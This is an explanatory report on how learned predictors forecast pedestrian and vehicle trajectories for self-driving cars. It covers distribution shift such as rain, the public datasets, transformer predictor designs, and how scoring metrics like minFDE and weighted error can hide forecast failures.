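# Predicting how pedestrians and vehicles will move when conditions change

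## What is trajectory prediction, and what does it mean for conditions to shift?

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, is the task of estimating where road users will be over the next few seconds, given where they have just been and what surrounds them. Self-driving vehicles rely on it to choose a safe path. Most current methods are machine-learning models trained on large collections of recorded traffic, and their accuracy depends on how closely new traffic resembles those recordings. A change of weather, city or local habit can make traffic differ from the recordings. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) write in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, a set of tests for this weakness, that learned predictors still tend to "degrade sharply" in situations their training data represents poorly.

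A self-driving car travelling at 36 km/h (10 metres per second) is 40 metres from a pedestrian standing at the kerb. It will reach her in four seconds. To stop gently, slowing by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres, which leaves 15 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to decide whether to brake. If it waits until she steps out, it may have to brake hard, but if it brakes for everyone who stands near a road, it will make little progress. It needs to estimate now where she might be in one, two and four seconds, and how likely each possibility is. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), who built the *Shifts* dataset to study changing conditions, give the same reason for forecasting: a vehicle takes time to change speed, and sudden changes are uncomfortable or dangerous for the people inside.

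Researchers call the self-driving car the ego vehicle and any other moving road user in the scene, such as the pedestrian, an agent.

### From sensors to a planned path

The forecast comes late in a chain of processing steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw images and clouds of points. A detector, usually a neural network, draws a box around each object in a frame and labels it with a type such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". A tracker then links the boxes across frames and sensors to form a track for each agent, which records its position and speed over time. The predictor uses these tracks and a map to produce a set of possible future paths. The planner uses those paths to choose the ego vehicle's own path, which determines its steering and braking. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes forecasts as the primary input to planning.

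Mistakes early in the chain affect the later steps. If the tracker swaps two people who pass each other, the predictor uses the wrong past movements for both. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that even ordinary imprecision in the bounding boxes limits how accurate any forecast can be.

Forecasting data also leaves out much of the scene. The Shifts data records only each pedestrian's position and velocity, five times a second, with acceleration and orientation added for vehicles. It doesn't record an umbrella, a raised hood or a glance towards the car. Some datasets now include more. Waymo's *Motion* page, the official description of its forecasting data, lists lidar points and encoded camera images for the one second before the forecast begins. However, tracks and a map remain the standard input.

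The model receives a stretch of past movement, called the history, and must forecast a stretch of future movement, called the horizon. Waymo provides one second of history and sets an eight-second horizon, with ten samples a second, so a model receives ten past positions and the present one and must predict eighty more. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the eleven positions provided are nearly the same. The data also includes the changing state of traffic lights and a map of fixed surroundings, such as lane centres, road edges, crosswalks and stop signs.

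Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, describe the model as a function that takes X, the observed states of all agents over the history, and returns an estimate of Y, their states over the horizon. In this report, X also includes the map.

A single estimate is often a poor answer. The pedestrian will probably either cross or wait, but the average of those two futures has her standing in the traffic lane, which is unlikely. Predictors therefore usually propose several distinct futures, called modes, with a probability for each. *MotionLM* (2023) describes Waymo's benchmark as requiring six trajectories for each target agent, each with a likelihood.

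### Why pedestrians are a different problem from vehicles

A moving car has momentum, can't turn sharply and has a lane to follow, so it tends to move in the next second much as it did in the last. A pedestrian can stop, turn round or set off within a step, and can leave the pavement anywhere.

Road layout seems to constrain pedestrians much less than vehicles. Ettinger and colleagues trained a small neural network on the Waymo data with and without map features, and measured the average distance between the true path and the closest of six predicted paths over eight seconds. Adding the map cut the error for vehicles from 2.63 to 1.54 metres (about 41%), but for pedestrians only from 0.73 to 0.66 metres (about 10%). These results come from one simple baseline model on one dataset.

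Prediction errors in metres are smaller for pedestrians than for vehicles because people move slowly. Wilson and colleagues warn against concluding that pedestrians are easier to predict, since a small error about a pedestrian can matter more than a large one about a vehicle. For example, half a metre at the kerb separates someone who is waiting from someone who is in the road.

Pedestrians are also scarcer than vehicles in driving data. In one test by Wilson and colleagues, 677 (about 7%) of the 9,955 agents to be forecast were pedestrians and 8,713 were vehicles. Ettinger and colleagues count at least one pedestrian in 57% of Waymo scenes, but only 33.5% of the scenes in the standard validation set require a forecast for one. This scarcity gives a model fewer pedestrian examples to learn from. It also means that a score pooled over all agents would barely change if the model got much worse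 at forecasting pedestrians, in rain or any other condition. The simple baseline in the Wilson test had an average error of 2.48 metres over all agents and 0.69 metres for pedestrians. Doubling the pedestrian error would have raised the overall average only to about 2.53 metres.

### Distribution shift

Recorded traffic is a sample from a joint distribution p(X, Y), which gives the probability of each combination of past and future. It splits into two factors:

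p(X, Y) = p(X) · p(Y | X)

The factor p(X) describes how common each observed situation is, such as how often a pedestrian stands at a kerb with a car 40 metres away. The factor p(Y | X) describes the distribution of futures that follow from a given situation. Training fits the model to p(Y | X) using whichever situations were drawn from p(X).

Distribution shift is a difference between p(X, Y) in the training data and p(X, Y) in use. Test data is called in-distribution if it resembles the training data and shifted if it differs in some stated way. Machine learning ordinarily relies on the two distributions being the same, but Malinin and colleagues note that they seldom are outside the laboratory. *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, Yandex's task description for a competition on the Shifts data, notes that developers face a shift even on a new route in a familiar place.

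**Covariate shift** is a change in p(X) alone. Situations become more or less common, but each still leads to the same spread of futures. In an invented example, 5% of pedestrians in a model's training recordings reach the kerb running, but 40% do at a school crossing when school ends. A running child there is as likely to continue into the road as a running child anywhere else. If the model's average error is 0.5 metres for walkers and 1.5 metres for runners, who are rare in its training data, its overall error rises from 0.55 to 0.9 metres. More recordings of runners from any street would help.

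**Conditional shift** is a change in p(Y | X), meaning that the same observed situation leads to a different distribution of futures. For the pedestrian at the kerb, suppose that 30 in 100 people in her position step out ahead of the car on a dry day, but 50 in 100 do so in a downpour because they want to get indoors. The positions, speeds and map are identical in both cases, so a model that had learned the dry figure perfectly would still output 30% in the rain. More dry-weather recordings would not correct this error.

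The boundary between the two depends on what X contains. If X includes a rain indicator, the wet kerb and the dry kerb become different inputs, each with its own spread of possible futures. A model trained only on dry days then faces a covariate shift when it rains, because its training data contained no wet inputs. It would still need wet examples to learn how people and vehicles move in the rain. But without the indicator, it could not distinguish the two cases unless something else in the tracks, such as slower traffic, indicated the weather.

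Real shifts often change both p(X) and p(Y | X). Wilson and colleagues compare wintertime Detroit with Miami, where motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent, which is a change in p(X). They also caution that behaviour differs, so learned pedestrian motion might not carry over. That would be a change in p(Y | X), but they don't measure it. Such a gap in the evidence is typical, because vehicles are easy to count, whereas showing that people behave differently in the same situation requires matched situations from both places.

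Sensor noise alters the measurements without changing the behaviour. A standing pedestrian's measured position jitters by some centimetres from frame to frame, but the right forecast is still the one for a person standing still. A deliberate attack also alters the input, but an adversary chooses the alteration to do the most damage. Hagenus and colleagues give the example of black and white stickers that caused image classifiers to misread road signs. They define robustness to such disturbances as producing consistent forecasts when the history changes slightly. That is a sensible aim against noise and attacks, but it does not help with conditional shift, where the correct forecast changes even though the history does not. A model that passes every test with jittered inputs can therefore still make wrong forecasts in a downpour.

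Noise and shift overlap when the amount of noise changes. A model adapts to the amount of jitter in its training tracks, and if bad weather makes the measurements noisier, that is a change in p(X). Rain might therefore affect a forecast through the sensors, the mix of situations on the street and people's choices, and we cannot tell from a rise in error alone which of them is responsible.

### The main public datasets

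Measuring how rain affects forecasts requires recordings labeled with the weather, and few of the standard datasets are known to have such labels. The Waymo and Argoverse 2 entries below follow the developers' field lists, on Waymo's page and Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting* page. The nuScenes history is the 8-second scene length minus the 6-second horizon. ETH and UCY are older datasets of pedestrian movement that researchers usually use together. A dash means that the sources in the last column do not give the information.

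| Dataset | Agents to forecast | History | Horizon | Weather label | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | Vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | 1 s | 8 s | None listed | Waymo |
| Argoverse 2 | Vehicles, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians | 5 s | 6 s | None listed (city is) | Wilson and colleagues; Argoverse |
| nuScenes | Vehicles | 2 s | 6 s | – | Ettinger and colleagues; Wilson and colleagues |
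| Shifts | Vehicles | 5 s | 5 s | No precipitation, rain, sleet or snow | Malinin and colleagues |
| ETH/UCY | Pedestrians | – | – | – | Ettinger and colleagues |

None of these datasets is well suited to testing predictions of how pedestrians move in the rain. Shifts labels the weather, but its task is to predict only vehicles, and pedestrians appear as part of the surroundings. Waymo and Argoverse 2 score pedestrian forecasts but have no weather field, so researchers cannot simply select the wet scenes. Argoverse 2 was recorded over several seasons, "from snowy to sunny", but its forecasting files contain only tracks and maps, so researchers cannot check camera images for rain. ETH and UCY record pedestrians, but Ettinger and colleagues group them with datasets that are far smaller, cover only around ten places or do not focus on driving.

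Even in Shifts, only about 19,000 of the 600,000 scenes (roughly 3%) are labeled as rain, and about 87% have no precipitation. In the standard split, the training scenes all come from Moscow and have no precipitation, while the shifted test scenes come from other cities and include both wet and dry weather. City and weather therefore change together unless researchers split the data differently.

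The three large collections also differ from everyday traffic. Waymo's dataset and Argoverse 2 contain scenes selected from driving logs for interactions and unusual manoeuvres, because their developers thought most driving was too uneventful to teach a model much. Yandex favoured scenes in which its existing predictor had made mistakes and places where its cars drove less often. The mix of situations on an ordinary dry street therefore differs from the mix in a model's training data, even without a change in the weather.

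## How does a learned predictor turn past movement into forecasts?

The simplest predictor assumes that an agent will keep its present speed and direction. If x₀ is its position now and v is its velocity, the constant-velocity forecast for h seconds ahead is

x(h) = x₀ + h · v

A constant-velocity forecast places a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second 5.6 metres further on after four seconds. If she is standing at the kerb, her velocity is close to zero, so the forecast leaves her there even if she is about to step out. The forecast is also sensitive to noise. If the velocity is calculated from two positions a tenth of a second apart and one is off by 5 centimetres, the velocity is wrong by 0.5 metres per second and the four-second forecast by 2 metres. Averaging over more positions reduces that error, but the forecast then reacts later when she starts to move.

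Even so, learned models don't beat constant velocity by much when each makes only one forecast. Knittel, Antonello and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Pedestrian Prediction Models from Trajectory and Appearance Data*, used one second of history to forecast three seconds of movement for pedestrians in the nuScenes data. At three seconds, the root-mean-square error was 0.84 metres for constant velocity and 0.73 metres for the most likely path from DiPA, a neural network. They then built a harder test, in which half the cases were ones where constant velocity had been wrong by at least half a metre on average. The errors rose to 1.47 metres for constant velocity and 1.25 metres for DiPA. Adding acceleration to the constant-velocity formula made its forecasts worse, because acceleration is harder to estimate from noisy positions. DiPA can also predict several possible paths, which constant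 velocity cannot. On the full data, the closest of its five paths ended 0.28 metres from the pedestrian's actual position on average, though having five guesses makes a close one more likely.

Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár's social force model, published in 1995, adds the pedestrian's goal and surroundings. It treats her as a particle that accelerates under attraction and repulsion. In a common simplified form,

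dv/dt = (s·e − v)/τ + Σⱼ A exp(−dⱼ/B) nⱼ

The first term attracts the pedestrian to her destination, where e is the direction to it, s is the speed she prefers and τ is the time she takes to adjust. The second term adds a push from each person, wall or vehicle j. The push acts along nⱼ, which points away from j, and fades with the distance dⱼ. A sets its strength and B its range. The original model also allows attraction to particular people or things, such as friends or window displays.

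If the pedestrian at the kerb wants to cross the street, prefers to walk at 1.4 metres per second and adjusts her speed in half a second, the model's first term alone accelerates her at 2.8 metres per second squared. An approaching car adds a term that opposes this acceleration, so the model can represent her hesitation. But someone has to supply her destination, and in practice it is unknown whether she wants to cross. Learned predictors replace these hand-written terms with functions fitted to recorded traffic.

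### From recurrent networks to transformers

Social-LSTM, from 2016, used a recurrent network, which reads a track one step at a time and carries a numerical summary forward. A pooling layer combined the summaries of people near each other, so each forecast could depend on the neighbours. Recurrent networks like this feed each predicted position back in to predict the next one. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mode-as-Sequence* that this lets early errors accumulate over a long horizon.

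Many early driving models drew the road and its users as an overhead image and processed it with an image-recognition network. This took a lot of computation and rounded positions to the nearest pixel. VectorNet (2020) kept the coordinates by representing lanes and road users' past paths as chains of points. It connected these in a graph, a network of nodes in which each node updates its numbers using those of the others. LaneGCN passed information along connected lanes.

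From 2022, HiVT, the Motion Transformer (MTR) and Wayformer made transformers prominent in motion forecasting. A transformer uses attention, an operation that updates the network's representation of each element of the scene with weighted information from the others. The network computes new weights for every scene. QCNet followed in 2023, and Zhou and colleagues still use its encoder in their 2026 system.

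### Inside a transformer predictor

SHARP, which Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *SHARP*, designed to run in real time, is a fairly plain example of the current type.

The model takes in the agents and lane segments within a fixed radius of the agent it is forecasting, here a pedestrian waiting at a kerb. It expresses every track relative to the pedestrian's latest position and heading, and every lane segment relative to that segment's centre. The pedestrian's past positions all become points within a few centimetres of (0, 0). Someone waiting at a kerb in another city produces almost the same numbers, so the model doesn't have to learn the pattern of waiting separately for every street.

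The model encodes each agent's track, a table with one row per time step, as a single vector called a token. A linear layer turns each row into a longer list of numbers, attention relates the rows to one another, and the model keeps the largest value in each column. A small network encodes points sampled along each lane segment's centreline in much the same way. A scene with the pedestrian, one approaching car and ten lane segments therefore becomes twelve tokens.

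**Relative position.** Local coordinates don't record where things are relative to each other, so the model adds to each token an encoding of its type and its position and heading relative to the pedestrian. The car's token now represents a vehicle 40 metres away that is heading towards her.

**Attention among agents and map.** The network computes three vectors from each token, called a query q, a key k and a value u. When it updates token i, the weight it gives to token j is

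wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√D) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√D)

where D is the length of the vectors. The update is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼuⱼ. Suppose that, for the pedestrian's token, the scaled products qᵢ·kⱼ/√D are 2 for the car, 1 for the nearest lane and 0 for a side street, and ignore the other tokens. The weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so her updated token depends mostly on the car. Training determines how the network forms these vectors, and nobody tells it that cars matter to people at kerbs.

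Attention compares every token with every other, which takes a lot of computation in large scenes, so MTR restricts it to nearby elements. *EDA* (2023), which builds on MTR, takes in 768 map lines but gathers only the 128 closest to each path it is working on.

**Decoding.** The decoder starts with K vectors called mode queries, whose initial values are also learned in training. Each query takes in information from the scene tokens through attention, and two small networks then turn it into a path and a probability. For the pedestrian, the queries might produce one path that stays at the kerb, one that goes straight across the road and one that crosses diagonally.

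MTR gives its queries a more definite starting point by clustering the endpoints of the paths in the training data and assigning one query to each cluster. It then refines its predicted paths over several layers. *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* (2024) describes how the path predicted at each layer determines where the next layer collects information. SHARP omits this repeated refinement because the gain in accuracy is too small to justify the added delay. It processes the scene in windows of about a second and carries its scene tokens from one window to the next, so it can forecast the movement of a pedestrian who has just appeared from behind a van and improve the forecast as her track gets longer.

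### The forecast as a mixture

K paths with probabilities do not yet show how far the agent might stray from each path. Many models therefore output a Gaussian mixture, which surrounds every predicted position with a bell-shaped spread:

p(Y | X) = Σₖ πₖ ∏ₜ N(yₜ; μₖₜ, Σₖₜ)

Here πₖ is the probability of mode k, and the K probabilities add up to one. N is the Gaussian density, μₖₜ is the position that mode k predicts at time step t, and the matrix Σₖₜ gives the size and shape of the spread around that position. According to *LiMTR* (2024), an extension of MTR, the model describes each step with five numbers: two coordinates, two spreads and the correlation between them. So Waymo's eighty future steps take 400 numbers per mode, plus one probability.

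The product over t treats the errors at different steps as independent once the mode is fixed. This is a simplification because a pedestrian who is ahead of the predicted position after one second will probably still be ahead after two.

Training compares the mixture with the recorded future y* and adjusts the network to reduce the negative log-likelihood:

L = −log Σₖ πₖ ∏ₜ N(y*ₜ; μₖₜ, Σₖₜ)

This example uses only the pedestrian's distance into the road after four seconds. Suppose the model gives 70% probability to a mode at 0 metres and 30% to a mode at 4 metres, each with a standard deviation of half a metre. If she crosses and ends at 4 metres, the loss is about 1.4. If the model had given crossing only 3%, the loss would have been about 3.7. The loss therefore penalises a model for giving little probability to what happened, as well as for putting its paths in the wrong place.

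Zhou and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution, which penalises large errors less steeply, and their confidence scores do not have to add up to one.

### Winner-takes-all training

Each recording contains only one of the possible outcomes. If a pedestrian waited but could also have crossed, the training data contain only waiting as the correct answer for that moment.

Suppose 100 recordings show a pedestrian with the same past movement at the kerb. In 70 of them she is still there after four seconds, and in 30 she is 4 metres into the road. A single path fitted by squared error would end at the average, 1.2 metres into the road. A mixture could place one mode on each group, but Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, explain that training directly on the likelihood often makes all the modes nearly identical. If the modes start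 out alike, training on each recording adjusts them all in a similar way, so they tend to stay alike.

Winner-takes-all training, which Wu and colleagues trace to the MultiPath model of 2019, corrects only one path per recording. It first finds the path closest to what happened:

k* = argminₖ ‖μₖ − y*‖

It then applies the loss to that path alone:

L = −log πₖ* − Σₜ log N(y*ₜ; μₖ*ₜ, Σₖ*ₜ)

The first term raises the winning path's probability, which lowers the probabilities of the other paths. The second term moves the winning path towards the recorded one and leaves the other paths where they are.

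Suppose the model starts with one path that ends 1 metre into the road and another that ends at 2 metres. The first is closer to all 70 people who waited, and the second is closer to all 30 who crossed. Training therefore moves the first path to 0 metres and the second to 4, and their probabilities settle at 70% and 30%. Wu and colleagues show that this is in effect K-means clustering, a standard way to sort data into groups, because the best position for each path is the average of the recordings closest to it.

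Winner-takes-all works less well when there are many more paths than distinct behaviours, because it divides one behaviour among several paths and each path gets only part of that behaviour's probability. MTR and Wayformer, for example, start with 64 paths and cut them down to five or six afterwards. If two waiting paths have 35% each and six crossing paths have 5% each, a planner that keeps the two most likely paths receives two versions of waiting and no crossing, although crossing has a total probability of 30%.

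How a few paths are chosen from many can greatly affect accuracy. When Wu and colleagues kept Wayformer's five likeliest paths on nuScenes, the closest of them ended 8.29 metres from the truth on average. Merging neighbouring paths into five groups cut this to 3.05 metres, close to the 2.98 metres from a model they had trained to output only five. Recomputing the probabilities so that nearby paths shared the credit cut the error to 5.70 metres without changing the paths. Good forecasts were already among the 64, but they weren't always ranked in the top five. Merging can, however, produce a path that falls between two real options. On Waymo data, it more than halved Wayformer's final error but raised the share of cases in which every path missed by more than the allowed distance from 70% to 76%.

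Zhou and colleagues say that winner-takes-all causes "mode collapse", while Wu and colleagues say that it prevents it. They disagree mostly because they define the term differently. Wu and colleagues use it for cases where all the predicted paths coincide, while Zhou and colleagues also include cases where several paths are near-copies of one manoeuvre. Both groups find that winner-takes-all makes the predicted probabilities worse.

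Zhou and colleagues' ModeSeq system generates its paths one at a time, with each path depending on those before it. Training credits the earliest path that is close enough to the truth, even if a later one is closer. Compared with winner-takes-all training on the same network, this improved coverage, reducing the share of misses from 15.0% to 14.6%, but made the closest path slightly less precise, raising its average error from 0.556 to 0.570 metres.

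### What the model receives and what it does not

*Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) uses a typical set of inputs: the agent's own track, its neighbours' tracks, the lane lines and the traffic light states. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) describes each agent at each moment by its position, velocity, heading and category. Zhou and colleagues add the size of the agent's bounding box.

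Some researchers also supply sensor data. LiMTR adds the agent's lidar points, ten times a second, which can convey something of its shape and posture. For pedestrians, Knittel and colleagues tried cropped camera images and the positions of 17 points on the body. They reasoned that a pedestrian's gait changes as she sets off, before she has moved far enough for the movement to stand out from the noise.

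On the harder test, body points reduced the probability-weighted error at three seconds from 1.46 to 1.28 metres, so the model had become better at estimating which future was likely. But the average error of its closest path rose from 0.23 to 0.34 metres, because its paths covered fewer of the ways people moved. The camera crops brought no clear benefit. The data may have hidden part of the advantage over using tracks alone, because smoothing had made some recorded tracks start to move before the person in the video did. A model that uses only tracks can base its forecasts on this early movement, which would not be available on the road.

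| Cue | Usual place in current predictors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Past position, speed and heading | Standard | Xu and colleagues |
| Agent type; size | Type standard, size common | Xu and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| Tracks of neighbours | Standard | Vivekanandan and colleagues |
| Lane lines | Standard | Prutsch and colleagues |
| Traffic-light states | Common where the data include them | Vivekanandan and colleagues |
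| Lidar points | Occasional | *LiMTR* |
| Body pose or camera image | Occasional | Knittel and colleagues |
| Weather, road grip, visibility | Usually absent | – |

None of these designs has a separate input for the weather, how slippery the road is or how far people can see, although a camera crop might happen to include an umbrella or a wet pavement. The predictor can therefore still receive the same input at the wet kerb as at the dry one.

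### What leads the rankings in 2026

Waymo is not running formal contests in 2026, according to its *Challenges* page, but its leaderboards still accept entries. The latest contest results are therefore from 2025, and newer leaderboard entries may have scored better than them.

A parallel version of ModeSeq won the 2025 contest described on Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page. The task was to predict the joint future of two agents that affect each other. In the ranking that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, the winner's closest joint forecast ended an average of 1.69 metres from the truth, and the next best figure was 2.09 metres. *Parallel ModeSeq* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the team's contest report, notes that the system neither combined several models nor pruned a larger set of paths.

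Waymo ranks forecasts for individual agents by Soft mAP. Its *Motion Prediction* page explains that the score is higher when a model gives its highest confidence to a path that matches the true one. The best test score in Zhou and colleagues' comparison is 0.497, from a later version of MTR that combines several models and uses lidar. An ensemble of ModeSeq models without lidar reaches 0.474. Its final error is smaller for pedestrians than for vehicles (0.71 against 1.40 metres), but its likeliest path runs into another road user in 26% of pedestrian cases, compared with 5% of vehicle cases. Pedestrians walk close together, which may explain part of the gap.

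Argoverse 2 ranks entries by the final error of the closest of six paths, plus a penalty that grows as the model's probability for that path falls. Xu and colleagues compared published systems on its test set, leaving out ensembles:

| Model | Year | How it produces a path | Final error (m) | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2022 | Whole path at once, from typical endpoints | 1.44 | 1.98 |
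| QCNet | 2023 | Whole path proposed, then refined | 1.29 | 1.91 |
| DeMo | 2024 | Separate queries for direction and for movement over time | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| DONUT | 2025 | Segment by segment, refining each | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| MoCAR | 2026 | Segment by segment, as numerical codes | 1.17 | 1.83 |

Zhou and colleagues label the same MTR score as the result of an ensemble, so the first row may overstate MTR's performance. The newest systems lead by small margins. DONUT improves on QCNet's ranking score by about 6%, and MoCAR, which came a year later, does not beat DONUT. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) reports a system that matches DeMo's ranking score with less delay. *IMR* (2026) reports a gain of 0.06 over QCNeXt, the previous leader, in the separate ranking for predicting several agents at once.

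The clearest change in design is that predictors now generate a path piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. MotionLM did this in 2023 with a fixed vocabulary of small movements. MoCAR instead compresses each 1.5-second segment into a continuous code of 24 numbers, so four codes cover the six-second horizon. After each segment, it moves its reference point to the predicted endpoint and collects the lanes and agents nearby. If the pedestrian steps out, the second segment of her crossing path can therefore account for the traffic near her new position in the road.

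Generating the path segment by segment helps most when the path bends. Xu and colleagues picked out 3,007 cases in which the agent's heading changed by at least 45 degrees. In those cases, MoCAR's final error was 1.99 metres and QCNet's was 2.37. On the remaining cases the two were almost level, at 1.07 and 1.10 metres. MoCAR is slower, taking 67 milliseconds per scene against QCNet's 36. As in recurrent networks, errors can also build up from one segment to the next, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particular risk in sharp or rare manoeuvres.

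Other parts of the design have changed less. *LAMP* (2026) builds directly on MTR, and MoCAR still trains its paths by winner-takes-all. Vivekanandan and colleagues also keep winner-takes-all, but their decoder starts from complete paths retrieved from a library of feasible movements, so an engineer can inspect the retrieved paths that the model then adjusts.

End-to-end driving models, which learn to map sensor data to the vehicle's own path, do not compete in these rankings. Some, such as UniAD and VAD, train prediction and planning together, but Waymo's end-to-end contest scores the ego vehicle's path, not forecasts for the people around it. The distinction between end-to-end models and motion predictors is also less sharp than the term "end-to-end" suggests. *VL-DPO* (2026) starts with a MotionLM-type predictor and tunes it on Waymo's end-to-end data, using a vision-language model to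 choose among candidate paths. Its predictor still receives a road map, traffic-light states and the tracks of other agents, which separate systems extract beforehand.

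## How is a forecast scored, and what can the scores miss?

To score a model, researchers give it the first part of a recorded scene and measure how far its forecast is from what the road user did next. This is simple when the model makes one forecast. When it outputs six paths with probabilities, researchers have to decide which path to measure and whether the probabilities should count.

### Distance from the true path

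Suppose path k has predicted positions μₖₜ, and the true positions are y*ₜ over T time steps. Its average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are

ADEₖ = (1/T) Σₜ ‖μₖₜ − y*ₜ‖

FDEₖ = ‖μₖT − y*T‖

The most common benchmark scores, minADE and minFDE, take the smallest of these errors over the K paths:

minADE = minₖ ADEₖ

minFDE = minₖ FDEₖ

Benchmarks apply these formulas differently. *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports the average error of the path with the closest endpoint, whereas Malinin and colleagues report the smallest average error of any path. The number of paths also varies, from five in the Shifts tests to as many as 20 on ETH/UCY. Errors in metres from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

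The miss rate is the share of cases in which none of the predicted paths ends within a set distance of the true endpoint. On Argoverse the distance is 2 metres, which is lenient for pedestrians. If a pedestrian steps 1.9 metres into the road, a forecast that only had her staying at the kerb does not count as a miss.

Navarro and colleagues define the collision rate as the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes within 0.25 metres of another agent's true path. It measures how often forecasts pass through other road users, not how often the ego vehicle would crash.

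### Scores that use the probabilities

Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb crosses, and after four seconds she is 5.6 metres away. The model had given a probability of 0.9 to a path that stays at the kerb and 0.1 to a crossing path that ends 0.3 metres from her true position. Its scores for this one case differ widely:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| minFDE | Error of the closest path | 0.3 m |
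| Error of the likeliest path | Error of the waiting path | 5.6 m |
| Weighted FDE, Σₖ πₖ FDEₖ | 0.9 × 5.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 5.07 m |
| Brier-minFDE, minFDE + (1 − p)² | 0.3 + (1 − 0.1)² | 1.11 |
| Negative log-likelihood | −ln Σₖ πₖ exp(−FDEₖ²/2) | 2.35 |

In the Brier score, p is the probability the model gave to its closest path. The penalty is at most 1 and is added to an error in metres, so it makes a large difference for pedestrians, whose forecast errors are often below a metre, and a small one for a vehicle forecast that is 5 metres off.

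The last row shows a simplified form of cNLL, the likelihood score that Malinin and colleagues use. cNLL resembles the training loss for a mixture, but fixes the spread around every predicted position at 1 metre and removes a constant, so that a perfect forecast made with complete certainty scores zero. The table applies it to the final position only. Without a crossing path, the model would have scored 15.7.

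Now suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30 in 100 people in her position cross on a dry day and 50 in 100 in a downpour. The paths they take are the same. The model gives crossing 30% in both cases, and each of its two paths ends 0.3 metres from the people who choose that option and about 5.6 metres from the others. The average scores are then:

| Score | Dry day | Downpour | Downpour, after correcting the model to 50% |
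|---|---|---|---|
| minFDE | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Weighted FDE | 2.53 m | 2.95 m | 2.95 m |
| Brier-minFDE | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The downpour leaves minFDE unchanged, although the model now badly underestimates how many people will cross. If rain changes how often people cross but not the paths they take, a test that reports only minFDE will show almost no effect. So an unchanged minFDE in wet weather is weak evidence that forecasts are as good as on a dry day.

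The weighted error rises in the downpour, but correcting the model's probability does not reduce it. The correction improves only the Brier score and the likelihood. With two possible outcomes, both are lowest on average when the model states the true probabilities. With more outcomes, this remains true of the likelihood but not of the Brier penalty. If three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a model gets the lowest average Brier penalty by stating about 61%, 35% and 3%.

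### The trouble with weighted error

On the dry day, a model that correctly assigned 70% to waiting and 30% to crossing had a weighted error of 2.53 metres. Assigning 100% to waiting would have lowered the error to 1.89 metres, so a model can score better by leaving out the possibility of crossing.

Malinin and colleagues show that a model gets the best average score by placing all its paths where the expected distance to the true future is smallest, a position called the geometric median. This is because the weighted error is a sum with one term per path, and the expected size of each term does not depend on where the other paths go. They note that at a T-junction where cars turn either left or right, the best-scoring forecast goes straight on.

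In their example, an outcome is equally likely to fall near +10 or near −10, with a standard deviation of 1 around each. One model predicts both peaks with equal weight. Whichever peak the outcome falls near, one prediction is about 0.8 away on average and the other is about 20 away, so the weighted error is about 10.4. A second model places both predictions at 0, where the outcome almost never falls, yet it scores better, with an error of about 10.0.

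The paper reports values of 201.5 and 101.5, which are close to the averages of the squared distances. With plain distance, which ADE uses, the useless forecast has a much smaller advantage. Almost any point between the two peaks scores about 10.0, so the weighted error barely distinguishes a good forecast from a bad one in this example. The likelihood score separates them clearly, at about 1.2 for the two peaks and 50.5 for the middle.

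The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. On the full evaluation set of the Shifts data, Malinin and colleagues compared two groups of five models, one using BC, which is based on a recurrent network, and the other using DIM, which represents the whole distribution of paths. DIM had the lower minADE (0.77 metres against 0.82) and the better likelihood score, but BC had the lower weighted error (1.08 metres against 1.49). They suggest that DIM spreads its paths more widely, which makes it more likely that one is close to the true path but adds needless variety in simple scenes.

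### How many guesses a model may make

A model can improve its minADE just by making more guesses. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) argues that the minimum can reward "lucky" samples, because a vehicle on the road cannot identify in advance which guess will be closest. It reports the average error over 20 predictions instead. One lucky guess no longer sets the score, but an average is a weighted error with equal weights, so it again penalises a model for covering both waiting and crossing.

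Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, measured the effect of extra guesses in a working driving system. They replayed 18 recordings from a self-driving car in Tartu, Estonia, lasting 4 hours 15 minutes in total, through the car's own software. Four learned predictors and a constant-velocity model received pedestrian tracks from its detector and tracker. Every 0.4 seconds the predictors used 3.2 seconds of history to forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The table gives the average error of the closest path, in metres:

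| Predictor | 1 guess | 5 guesses | 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| SGNet | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| GATraj | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 | 1.91 | – |

With one guess each, constant velocity beat all four learned models. With five guesses, two of the learned models beat it, and with ten, all three that were tested did. GATraj's error halved with more guesses, although the model had not changed.

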